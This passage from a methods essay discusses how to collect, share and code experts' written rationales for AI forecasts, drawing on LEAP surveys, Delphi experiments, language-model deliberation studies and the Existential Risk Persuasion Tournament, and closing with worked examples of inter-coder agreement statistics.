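Panelists wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in LEAP's first three surveys, according to Murphy and colleagues. Experts supplied more than 460,000 of these and superforecasters roughly 140,000, so nearly two-thirds of the text came from the public. The average expert rationale was 92 words long, which implies about 5,000 of them. Superforecasters wrote at greater length:

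| Group | Rationales over 100 words | Rationales over 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25% | 8% |
| Superforecasters | 47% | 23% |

Longer texts have room for more reasons, so coders who only counted codes would probably conclude that superforecasters consider more reasons than experts do, when the superforecasters may only have written more. The same problem can arise within a group if people with unusual forecasts feel obliged to explain themselves more fully. Researchers can compare texts of similar length, or ask each person for their most important reason and code only that.

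Very short rationales are hard to code. Murphy and colleagues excluded panelists who averaged both under 15 minutes per survey and under 10 words per rationale, which removed two experts and 35 members of the public. They did not exclude people for speed alone because some panelists finish quickly after declining questions on which they have inside information. The rule is reasonable for forecasts but lenient for coding, since a person who takes 20 minutes and writes five words per question remains in the data. Coders will find almost no reasons in that person's answers, and should treat the absent reasons as missing data, not as reasons the person rejected.

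Losing inside information is more serious. Panelists who decline a question because they have such information may know more about it than anyone else, and the researchers get neither their forecasts nor their reasons.

LEAP awards prizes for the best rationales. People and language models judge them, and the organizers keep the scoring criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their rationales to them. Prizes give busy experts a reason to write more than a sentence, but they may also change what experts write. A panelist who wants to win might guess what the judges like and add statistics, counterarguments and other considerations that had no influence on the forecast. Another who doesn't care about the prize might give only the one reason that decided the forecast. Coders would then find six reasons in the first rationale and one in the second, partly because only the first panelist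 was trying to win. The secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking which kinds of reasons the prizes encourage.

### Reasons before or after the number

The order of the questions may affect both the forecast and the rationale. If experts give a number first, the request for reasons can't influence it, but they may then defend the number instead of explaining how they reached it. If they give their reasons first, they may think of something that changes the forecast. That could improve it, but it would also make the survey a worse measure of what experts believe when they aren't asked to explain themselves.

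LEAP's organizers do not fully control the order in which panelists give their forecasts and rationales. Panelists can edit their forecasts for a short time after each survey opens, and the analysis uses the final version, so someone could write a rationale for one number and then submit another.

There is little evidence on how large these effects are in surveys about AI. The OECD's experts changed their minds in meetings where they explained their judgments, but they also heard their colleagues' explanations and learned what the questions meant, so giving reasons may have played no part in the change. A proper test would randomly assign panelists to three groups, asking one for reasons first, one for the number first, and one for the number alone. If the first group's forecasts differed from the other two groups' forecasts, writing reasons would have changed them. Researchers could also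 check whether reasons predict forecasts better in the group that gave the number first. If so, some of the reasons' apparent explanatory power would probably come from people justifying numbers they had already chosen.

### Whether numbers are enough

Dan Schwarz, a co-founder of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, argued in *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024) that forecasters' facts, reasons and models are often more valuable than their final numbers, and that forecasting projects lose most of them. One of his examples was an analysis by 50 superforecasters of the origins of Covid-19. The published account mentioned that they had used base rates (how often similar things happened in the past), scientific evidence and the views of intelligence agencies, but not what they had learned from these. Ten of the 50 disagreed with the majority, and readers could not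 find out why.

Schwarz blamed the incentives of forecasting tournaments, which need many questions to identify the best forecasters statistically. Participants may face 30 to 50 questions at a time and can't spend ten hours on each. Even in a project on whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half per question. Schwarz also thought written arguments were not enough and preferred explicit models, because a reader who disputes a figure in a model can replace it and see how the conclusion changes.

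In the comments, one reader replied that rationales take a lot of work to produce and that numbers are useful without them, just as people rely on weather forecasts without studying the meteorology. The reader added that forecasts repeated over time show when opinion has shifted, and that forecasts from different people show where they disagree and therefore where discussing reasons would be most worthwhile. The reader also suspected that some decision makers ask for rationales mainly because they don't trust the numbers. Schwarz accepted that detecting shifts was probably the best case for bare numbers, but doubted that the other uses did much more than satisfy curiosity.

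The reply is stronger than Schwarz allowed when the aim is to study disagreement. Organizers can easily collect numbers from hundreds of people on every question, and could save long rationales or interviews for the questions with a wide spread. But they can't tell from the numbers whether people who agree do so for independent reasons, a point that a FutureSearch employee raised in the same discussion. Suppose three advisers each start from even odds that a fugitive is in a certain house, and each arrives at 70%. If they relied on entirely separate evidence, the combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If all three read the same report, the probability is still 70%. Similarly, three experts who expect AGI by 2040 because of one widely shared chart provide less evidence than three who reached that date for independent reasons.

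Another commenter thought the best rationales might never appear, because people who understand how AGI could be built may keep quiet for fear of hastening it or in the hope of building it first. Schwarz found this plausible, though less so than a few years earlier, since many people without a stake in the race had begun to discuss AGI.

Producing reasons has since become faster, at least for machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a trial in which FutureSearch's system forecast whether US respiratory infections will halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system gave a 7% probability and four groups of reasons, covering the number of viruses, the timetable of a project to end such infections, public willingness to use the treatments, and the lack of good data. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with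 another AI forecasting company, argues that software can ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit base rates and analysis. People often have to rely on judgment instead because the full analysis would take them too long.

Human rationales may therefore always omit part of what produced the forecast. Software can't supply what is missing, because the reasons it generates explain its own forecast, not the expert's. It could also make coding harder, since a panelist hoping for a prize can paste in a well-organized, software-generated list of considerations that played no part in the forecast.

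## Showing experts each other's answers and reasons

After the first round of a Delphi survey, the organizers have each expert's forecast and perhaps the reasons for it. What they show the panel before the next round limits what they can learn from any changes in the forecasts. Suppose an expert moves from 2070 to 2050 after reading an argument that AI systems will soon do most AI research. The expert may have overlooked that argument, which may explain part of the original disagreement. If the same expert moves after seeing only that the panel's median is 2045, the organizers learn nothing about why the expert's original date differed from the median.

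### What the panel can see between rounds

| Feedback | Possible causes of a changed forecast | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None; experts simply answer again | Second thoughts | Experts learn nothing from one another |
| Median and range | Second thoughts, or the pull of the majority | Experts can't see why others disagree |
| Reasons without numbers | Second thoughts, or a persuasive argument | Experts can't see how common each view is |
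| Numbers and reasons | Any of these | Researchers can't separate the causes without a comparison group |

RAND showed its panels reasons only from outliers. Rowe and Wright's (2001) review of Delphi research, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommends showing the average forecast together with rationales from every panelist. People who give similar forecasts may have different reasons, which other panelists can also learn from. Rowe and Wright call this advice tentative because nobody had directly compared showing everyone's rationales with showing only those of outliers.

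Showing every rationale gives panelists much more to read. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues tested whether it was too much. They asked 252 people recruited online ten short-term forecasting questions, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. After answering each question, participants saw between 6 and 18 other answers with rationales and could then revise their own. On a standard workload scale from 0 to 100, the median score was 53, about the same as for ordinary computer work, and it did not rise with the number of rationales. More varied arguments made the task feel harder only in the largest groups, by about 7 points. The rationales were short, however. LEAP's AI experts write 92 words each on average, so a panelist shown rationales from 18 colleagues would have about 1,700 words to read per question.

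Organizers can also replace the separate rounds with a real-time Delphi, in which experts see the current median and the reasons entered so far, and can return to revise their answers for as long as the survey is open. This saves time, since three conventional rounds usually take three or four months. But experts in the same survey may receive very different feedback, because early respondents see almost no answers or reasons and late ones see nearly all of them. Researchers who want to study changes of mind should make each expert enter a forecast before seeing anyone else's, and record what was on the screen at each revision.

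### Persuasion and the pull of the median

Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people change their minds because of the content of what they hear, from normative influence, in which they do so because others hold a different view. An expert who learns that twenty well-informed colleagues all expect an earlier date has some reason to expect one too. But the expert has learned only their opinions, and may be no better able to explain the new date than the old one.

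Both kinds of influence can narrow a panel's forecasts. In this invented example, five experts forecast the same milestone:

| Expert | First round | If everyone moves 40% of the way to the median | If A, B and C accept an argument for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2036 | 2045 |
| B | 2035 | 2039 | 2050 |
| C | 2045 | 2045 | 2055 |
| D | 2065 | 2057 | 2065 |
| E | 2085 | 2069 | 2085 |
| **Median** | 2045 | 2045 | 2055 |
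| **Range** | 55 years | 33 years | 40 years |

The individual answers help explain why the range narrowed, which the range alone can't do. The median can draw experts closer to 2045 but not past it, and it gives C, who already answered 2045, no reason to move. In the last column, B moves past the old median and C moves away from it, which suggests that something other than the median influenced them.

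The opposite inference is weaker, because a good argument can also move people toward the median. Suppose D and E had underestimated the growth of computing power and moved their forecasts earlier when a colleague pointed this out. Their new dates might be the same as in the middle column. Researchers could check whether the two mention computing power in their second rationales but not in their first, though people may borrow an argument to justify a move they made for other reasons. The best test is to show a particular reason to a randomly chosen half of the panel, while everyone sees the same median. If that half moves further, the reason caused the extra movement.

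Researchers also need to compare the same people in each round. If E stopped answering after the first round, the range would fall from 55 years to 35 without anyone changing their mind. Belton and colleagues note that panelists with dissenting views are more likely to drop out when many people leave a study, so this is a realistic danger.

### Experiments that compare types of feedback

The title of a paper by Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) asks whether the Delphi process makes forecasts more accurate or "simply induce[s] consensus" among forecasters. RAND's early experiments had suggested that it did both. Dalkey reported that answers drew closer together in most cases, mainly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy also rose where the researchers could check it. But an improvement between rounds could come from the feedback or from a second chance to think.

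In another RAND experiment, reported in *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) varied the feedback that two groups received before revising their answers to 20 general-knowledge questions. Adding each person's percentile rank within the group to the median and quartiles did not improve accuracy, but adding a relevant fact did, by a statistically significant amount.

*The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 1996) compared three procedures for forecasting economic and political events. In the first, participants revised their forecasts without feedback. In the second, they saw the group's means and medians, and in the third, they read other people's reasons but saw no averages. The researchers compared each participant's earlier and later forecasts and recorded how confident participants were, how expert they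 considered themselves, and how much they wanted each event to happen.

Accuracy rose under all three procedures, including the one without feedback, so a second chance to think was enough to produce some improvement. It rose most among people who had read reasons. They changed their forecasts less than people in the other two conditions, but their changes tended to be toward the right answer. The larger changes in the other conditions did not generally bring people closer to it.

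These results support a distinction between being persuaded by an argument and simply moving toward the median. People move toward a number more easily than they accept an argument, but arguments seem to be a better guide to when they should move. So organizers shouldn't judge feedback by how much it narrows the forecasts, because even if few people move after seeing reasons, those few may have learned something important.

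Nobody in the 1996 experiment saw both reasons and averages, so it doesn't show whether reasons work better with averages or without them. Rowe and Wright's later recommendation to combine them is based partly on a 1974 experiment by Best, which gave some evidence that reasons plus averages led to more accurate judgments than averages alone. People forecasting economic and political events can draw on many similar cases, which is harder for experts asked about AGI.

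The researchers concluded that their results broadly supported the "theory of errors", a common explanation of why Delphi surveys work. In this theory, the people who know least are the most willing to move toward the median, while those who know most keep their answers, so the median moves toward the better-informed members. This requires some members to know more than others. If nobody has relevant knowledge, the panel can still converge on a shared guess. In a 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow, which Rowe and Wright describe, staff of a computing company and naval personnel answered factual questions in separate panels. Over successive rounds, each panel became more accurate on questions from its own field and less accurate on questions from outside it.

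This is a concern for AI forecasts because it is unclear which experts are better informed. A computer scientist may know how language models work but not how quickly businesses adopt new machines, while an economist may know about adoption but not about the models. If each defers to the median on the other's subject, both may move closer to the truth, but if they overestimate their own knowledge, both will keep their original answers for the wrong reasons.

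Delphi surveys compare well with other ways of combining opinions. Rowe and Wright counted five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings, one in which they were less accurate, and one tie. Compared with the simple average of people who never interact, Delphi groups did better twelve times, worse twice, and tied twice. But these totals don't show that feedback caused the improvement. In experiments where a control group answered again without feedback, the usual practice of showing participants the group's averages either didn't help or did harm. The best number of rounds is also uncertain. One experiment found that estimates improved up to the fourth round, while another found that accuracy peaked at the third and then fell.

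Rowe and Wright advise organizers to stop when the experts' answers are stable, even if the experts still disagree. They write that if experts have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts, adding rounds to try to force a consensus would be a mistake. For researchers who want to explain disagreement, the differences that remain after several rounds are usually the most interesting, because the exchange has had a chance to remove misunderstandings and oversights.

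### Language models that read one another's forecasts

Researchers can repeat such experiments cheaply with language models. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament to groups of three models. The questions covered politics, economics, technology and science, and their answers became known after the models were trained but before the experiment. Each model made a forecast, read the forecasts and reasoning of all three, and then forecast again. Some groups contained three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5), while others contained three copies of one model. In half of the conditions, all three models received the same background information, and in the other half each received different facts.

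The researchers scored each group's median forecast with log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the actual outcome falls.

| Group | Background information | Before | After | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
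| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Reading other forecasts helped a little when they came from different models, but not when they came from copies. An improvement from 0.501 to 0.481 is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the correct answer from 60.6% to 61.8%. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not have been with the usual strict correction for four tests.

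Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of a model may share the same errors, so a copy's reasoning offers nothing new. That would fit Rowe and Wright's advice to recruit experts with varied backgrounds. The experiment could not show whether models benefit from pooling information, because the background facts did not improve even their first forecasts. It also could not separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the median, because every model received both numbers and reasons, and no group answered twice without feedback. Researchers could easily add those conditions. They can also give the same model the same question under each type of feedback, with no memory of the previous attempt, which is impossible with a human panel.

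### Designs that preserve disagreement

In a policy Delphi, the organizers try to bring out the full range of opinions rather than reach a consensus. Murray Turoff, an American researcher, developed it around 1970 for policy questions that have no single correct answer. On a typical questionnaire, panelists judge how probable a policy is and, separately, how desirable it is. The panel should be varied, and the organizers treat a well-explained disagreement as a useful result.

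Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Governing rapid technological change* to study the future of AI regulation in Europe. In April 2024 they invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-nine people took part, with 22 answering the first round, 19 the second and 12 both. In the first round, experts rated how likely and how desirable various developments were on five-point scales, ranked issues by importance, and could explain each answer. One statement they rated was that the EU would set up new ways for citizens to take part in governing AI, such as citizen panels.

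Asking experts how desirable a policy is helps to interpret their forecasts, since it can reveal wishful thinking. In this case, the experts tended to consider the most desirable policies, including greater citizen participation, less likely to happen. They broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their scope or technical details.

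The second round asked about specific policies instead of repeating the first round's questions, and the researchers mentioned only general findings from the earlier answers. They did this because the first round had produced too much text, they wanted new ideas more than agreement, and they had let new people join who had no earlier answers to revise. These choices were sensible for exploring policy, but they mean that nobody can tell whether reading a colleague's argument changed an expert's mind. The study is closer to two linked surveys than to a strict Delphi survey.

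A survey can preserve disagreement and still measure change if the organizers ask the same people the same question twice. They could group the reasons by the conclusion each supports and show the strongest ones on each side, along with the full distribution of forecasts instead of a median. If a panel is split between 2035 and 2075, the median may match nobody's view, and showing it can draw people toward a date that no argument supports.

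### A three-round study of 272 experts

The largest recent Delphi survey on AI to collect and share reasons is about risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in September, October and November 2025, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. To limit the workload, it had experts rate only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

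For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause within five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once assuming that organizations and governments would continue their existing practices, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. They also rated how vulnerable different groups and industries were, and how much responsibility each group had for dealing with the risk.

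Assuming existing practices continue, experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. With precautions, both fell to about 12%. Individual estimates varied widely, and Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

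In every round, experts could add comments explaining their ratings. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers showed them histograms of the panel's answers and the anonymous comments, with a language model's summary at the top. At least some experts read this material and argued with it in their comments. One complained that others were overlooking how often users deliberately provoke AI systems into producing toxic content. Another rejected the view that developers are mainly responsible for biased systems, comparing it to holding knife makers responsible for stabbings.

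The article gives no figure for how much the ratings changed between rounds, so it doesn't show whether these exchanges persuaded anyone. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate the changes. But the questionnaire automatically filled in each expert's earlier answers in later rounds, so an unchanged rating might come from someone who read every opposing comment and still disagreed, or from someone who just clicked through to the end. Asking experts to confirm each rating they keep would help distinguish the two.

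The machine-written summaries could also affect the results. The one about AI systems pursuing their own goals covered 12 comments and stated that skepticism "dominates" on whether practical precautions would be enough. A panelist in a hurry might read that sentence, which reports how common an opinion is, and skip the arguments below it. The researchers checked the language models' output, but even an accurate summary can pressure readers to join the majority.

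Agreement was most common at the ends of the scale. On vulnerability, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The definition of consensus may explain part of this gap. It required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be on the median itself (the article's supplement gives 50%). If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the panel must have chosen 5, so the item has met or nearly met the second requirement, whereas the median can be 3 even if far fewer than half chose 3.

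Saeri and colleagues distinguish the question of who is vulnerable to a risk, which is mostly factual and which better evidence could settle, from the question of who should be responsible, which depends largely on values. For example, experts may differ on how much blame belongs to a company that supplies computing power for a harmful system. An expert could accept every fact in a colleague's comment on responsibility and still keep the same rating. Forecasts of AI milestones are factual in principle, so experts have a better chance of persuading each other about them, but the evidence that could settle them may not exist for decades.

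### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had forecasters try to persuade one another about AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other large-scale threats. They estimated the probability of human extinction and of lesser catastrophes by various dates up to 2100, and answered many questions about the nearer future.

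The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and explained them. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they could discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. Next, the organizers put both groups in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team saw another team's forecasts and arguments before its members made their final forecasts. Unlike the members of a Delphi panel, participants could reply to one another directly.

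The organizers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations. Because they could not score forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, they also rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast. In principle, these rewards gave everyone a reason to write good arguments and to read the other side's.

In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director gave the main results for all causes combined. The figures for AI alone are in the last row:

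| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity becomes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Humanity becomes extinct because of AI | 3% | 0.4% |

(The experts in the last row are the AI specialists. In the interview, Karger tentatively gives 6% and 1% for AI, but these are the figures for all causes.) The AI specialists' estimate was about eight times that of the superforecasters, and the groups differed more on AI than on any other subject. They hardly moved toward each other after months of debate and millions of words of argument, even though each group knew how worried the other was and the specialists knew that the superforecasters had excellent forecasting records.

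This differs sharply from the RAND panels, where forecasts usually narrowed after one round of feedback. A panelist who sees an anonymous median may assume it comes from equally qualified people. In the tournament, everyone knew there were two groups with different expertise, and each had grounds for discounting the other. Superforecasters could think the specialists had chosen their field because they were already worried, and specialists could see the superforecasters as newcomers to the subject. Talking only to their own group at one stage may have strengthened these attitudes, but this is a guess, because no comparison group went straight to mixed teams.

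Critics of the tournament blamed shallow engagement for how little participants converged. Participants had dozens of questions to answer, and some may have skimmed the arguments about AI. But in 2023 the institute brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views, who spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone, and they also converged very little. Lack of time therefore seems unlikely to be the main explanation, although the institute had picked people at the extremes, who may be harder to persuade than a typical participant.

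Karger also considered whether superforecasters might know too little about AI, or experts might be biased toward high estimates. Either could explain why the two groups' forecasts differed at the start. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for why they still differed at the end, because the superforecasters had spent months with people who could supply the missing facts. Expert bias is more plausible, because someone who has built a career on studying a danger may find it hard to conclude that it is small.

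Another possibility is that the disagreement was only partly about AI. Participants who gave high probabilities to one kind of catastrophe tended to give high probabilities to others. Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how well they expect governments and other institutions to respond to a threat. Arguments about the abilities of future AI systems would not change these beliefs. If so, the reasons participants exchanged were often sincere but did not explain why the groups disagreed.

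The correlation could also reflect people's habits in reporting small probabilities. Some may avoid answers below 1%, while others are comfortable with one in ten thousand. The first group would appear worried about every risk and the second about none, even if they shared the same view of the world. Karger acknowledges that researchers don't know how to measure beliefs about very unlikely events reliably. In the institute's 2023 extinction survey, changing only the question format changed the answers enormously. These habits could explain part of the gap between 3% and 0.4%, but probably not why the specialists were more concerned about AI than about other threats.

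The rewards may also have been too weak to matter. A prize for persuasion encourages people to write good arguments but gives them no reason to accept anyone else's. Similarly, a superforecaster can win a prize for predicting others' answers by correctly predicting that the specialists will say 3%, while still believing 0.4%.

Participants who read an opposing argument may not have believed it, so the lack of convergence doesn't prove that the stated reasons were irrelevant to the forecasts. A forecast of 0.4%, for example, doesn't show whether a superforecaster accepted or rejected the claim that AI systems will seek power. Disagreement over that claim could explain the gap between the two groups only if superforecasters rejected it. To find out whether they did, the organizers would have had to list the main claims on each side and ask every participant, before and after the debate, how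 likely each claim was to be true.

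## Turning written reasons into codes

Few surveys ask every participant about every claim, so researchers usually have to infer what each expert believes by coding the written rationales. A code is a label for one type of reason, such as limits on computing power, and a codebook lists the codes with rules for applying them. Coding turns thousands of paragraphs into a table with one row per rationale and one column per code, which researchers can compare with the forecasts.

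### Drafting the codes

Researchers first choose the unit to code. Coders can record which types of reason appear anywhere in the whole rationale, or split the text into single reasons and label each one. Splitting keeps more detail, but two coders may divide the same paragraph differently, which makes their labels hard to compare. Coding whole rationales is usually good enough for a study of disagreement, because the goal is to explain a single forecast.

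Coding works best when each forecast has its own rationale. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which compares risk estimates from panels of people and of language models, respondents gave one rationale for two estimates, one about ransom and one about recovery, so a reason may have influenced either estimate or both. LEAP's panelists also write one rationale for a question that may cover 2027, 2030 and 2040. An expert might expect power shortages to hold AI back until 2030 but not afterward, so coders should note when a reason applies to only some of the years.

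Researchers can take codes from theory or from the experts' rationales. Codes fixed in advance let researchers test a theory and compare panels, but they miss reasons nobody expected, such as electric vehicles in LEAP's electricity question. Codes drawn from the rationales include such reasons but may not fit other panels.

The two can be combined. Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, analyzed the answers of 1,419 young Americans who explained why they would or wouldn't date a supporter of another political party. The researchers coded answers separately, met to compare their decisions, revised the scheme, and repeated this until they agreed. The final scheme had 15 codes in four groups: unwilling, willing, willing under certain conditions, and other.

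While readers are still drafting codes, it doesn't make sense to measure how often two of them agree. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* that agreement statistics assume a correct answer, while the aim of drafting is to notice as much as possible. They propose merging everyone's codes into one list and measuring what each person contributed. But covering more of the merged list doesn't necessarily mean a person's codes are better. When they told a language model to produce far too many codes, its coverage score went up.

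Researchers should draft the codes on a separate sample, perhaps a fifth of the rationales. If they draft and test the codes on the same texts, they may choose distinctions that in those texts happen to separate experts who predict early dates from those who predict late ones.

### A codebook for AI timelines

Each code needs a rule for when to apply it and a rule for when not to. The second rule matters most where two codes are close together, as with slow adoption and regulation in this example:

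| Code | Apply when the expert discusses | Do not apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Whether past progress will continue, speed up or flatten | Opinions of today's models with no claim about a trend |
| Compute or energy limits | Shortages of chips, electricity or the money to pay for them | AI's effect on electricity bills or the climate |
| Need for a new breakthrough | Whether current methods are enough to reach the milestone | General remarks that the problem is hard |
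| Slow adoption | Delays before people and businesses use AI that already works | Delays that laws cause (use "regulation") |
| AI speeding up AI research | AI doing enough research to accelerate its own development | Faster research in other fields, such as medicine |
| Regulation | Laws, courts or treaties that affect the development or use of AI | Companies' voluntary caution |

Coders also need to record whether each reason raises or lowers the forecast, since the topic alone may not show it, as with efficiency in LEAP's electricity question. Panelists also used trend extrapolation to support both high and low forecasts in LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a test of very difficult math problems. Murphy and colleagues quote one panelist with a high forecast who expected gains to accelerate because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Panelists with low forecasts often used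 the same curve to argue that the fastest progress was over.

For a question about dates, the direction can be "earlier" or "later". Coders should have a third option, "dismissed", for a consideration that the expert mentions but rejects. This separates experts who weighed an argument from those who never mentioned it.

A rationale can receive several codes. Hudde and Taflinger allowed more than one code per answer, but only within the same group, so no answer could be coded as both willing and unwilling. That rule suits a question about willingness but not a forecast, because a careful forecaster often gives reasons on both sides.

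The codebook also needs an "other" code for reasons that fit nowhere else. In Hudde and Taflinger's survey, 20% of the answers went into the "other" group, about half of them because their meaning was unclear. If many reasons under "other" are similar, the codebook is probably missing a code.

Here are two invented rationales for a question about when AI will outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation.

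> **Rationale A:** The length of the tasks AI can finish has been doubling for years, and I expect that to continue. Power for data centers will be scarce, which may delay progress by a year or two. But once AI does most of the research, it should be even faster.

> **Rationale B:** The curves look impressive, but curves like these always flatten. Today's models don't learn from experience, and making them bigger won't fix that. People say AI will automate its own research, but somebody still has to have the new idea. And hospitals and courts will take decades to change how they work.

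| Code | Rationale A | Rationale B |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Earlier | Later |
| Compute or energy limits | Later | – |
| Need for a new breakthrough | – | Later |
| Slow adoption | – | Later |
| AI speeding up AI research | Earlier | Dismissed |
| Regulation | – | – |

Rationale B is hard to code for two reasons. In the sentence about automated research, the expert rejects one argument and repeats another, that AI needs new ideas, and a hurried coder might record only one of them. The sentence about hospitals and courts is irrelevant to the question, which is about what AI can do, not who uses it. Coders should still apply "slow adoption", because the expert gave that reason, but they should also flag the mismatch, since the expert's late date may come partly from misreading the question.

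### Training coders and settling differences

Coders practice on rationales that won't be in the final analysis, compare their answers, and help rewrite any definitions they understood differently. The researchers then freeze the codebook. *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sadki, 2026) describes a strict version of this at The Geneva Learning Foundation, which runs courses for health workers. Any change to the frozen codebook there means coding every text again. The rule seems justified, because one revision added a keyword that was too broad, and the share of texts with that code rose from 13% to 60%.

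Each coder then codes the rationales alone. Afterward, the coders can settle differences by discussion, by asking a third person to decide, or by taking the majority view of three coders. Discussion produces the best explanations of difficult cases, but a senior researcher may win every argument, which is the same problem the Delphi method was meant to solve in committees. Whichever method they use, researchers need to keep the original codes and measure agreement on those, because agreement reached through discussion doesn't show how clear the codebook was.

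### Hiding the forecasts from the coders

Coders shouldn't know what number the expert gave. If an expert writes "Data centers are going up as fast as utilities can connect them," a coder who knows that the expert forecast 2032 will probably read it as a description of a rapid build-out, and one who sees 2065 will probably read it as a complaint about the power supply.

Suppose 100 rationales contain a sentence as ambiguous as this one, half of them from experts who forecast early dates and half from experts who forecast late dates. Coders who can't see the dates will interpret both halves in roughly the same way. Coders who can see them might mark all 50 sentences from early forecasters as "earlier" and the other 50 as "later". The codes would then correlate perfectly with the forecasts, but only because the coders had used the forecasts to choose them.

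Experts often repeat their forecasts in their written reasons, so removing the column of forecasts doesn't fully hide them from coders. One LEAP panelist wrote that a FrontierMath score in "the 70-80% plus range seems plausible by 2028". Someone who isn't coding should blank out such numbers but leave in dates that are part of the reason, such as the year a power plant will open. Coders also shouldn't see which group the writer belongs to, such as economists or AI company employees, because they may expect each group to hold certain views.

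Coders need to see the forecast to apply some codes. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) scores 55,463 rationales from forecasting tournaments for various patterns of reasoning. The most common pattern is that the rationale and the forecast align, which coders can't judge from the rationale alone. Researchers who want such a code should add it in a separate pass, after other coders have finished the rest.

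Instructions can also hint at the expected answer. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) had language models judge whether cognitive scientists treat certain mathematical models as descriptions of the brain or only as useful tools. Early versions of the prompt named one category as the default and indicated roughly how common each was. Removing these hints lowered the reliability score by about 0.04, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Likewise, a codebook for AI timelines shouldn't include the hint that forecasters who predict early dates tend to cite trends.

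Even with blind coding, counting "earlier" and "later" reasons would mostly measure the forecasts a second time, so researchers need to look at the specific codes instead. The same problem arises with LEAP's question about what will enable or block AGI.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders can agree on most rationales by luck, especially if a code is very common or very rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would be expected if each coder applied the code equally often but at random:

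kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when coders agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It can fall below 0 if they do worse than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether "slow adoption" applies to each of 100 rationales:

| | Coder 2 applies it | Coder 2 does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1 applies it** | 30 | 12 | 42 |
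| **Coder 1 does not** | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| **Total** | 38 | 62 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 50 = 80 rationales, so the observed agreement is 0.80. By chance, both would apply the code in 0.42 × 0.38 = 0.160 of cases, and neither would in 0.58 × 0.62 = 0.360. Using the unrounded products, the expected agreement is 0.519, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) = 0.58.

Researchers often treat a kappa above 0.6 as substantial agreement, and the coders fall just short of that. But with only 100 rationales, the usual approximate formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.75, so the true kappa could be above or below 0.6.

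Percentage agreement can mislead when a code is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 rationales. Both apply "regulation" to one of them, each applies it to four more that the other does not, and neither applies it to the remaining 91. They agree on 92% of the rationales, yet kappa is only 0.16, because coders who each use the code 5% of the time would agree on 90.5% by chance. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* excludes from its analysis patterns that appear in fewer than 1% of rationales, a rule the researchers set in advance.

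Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

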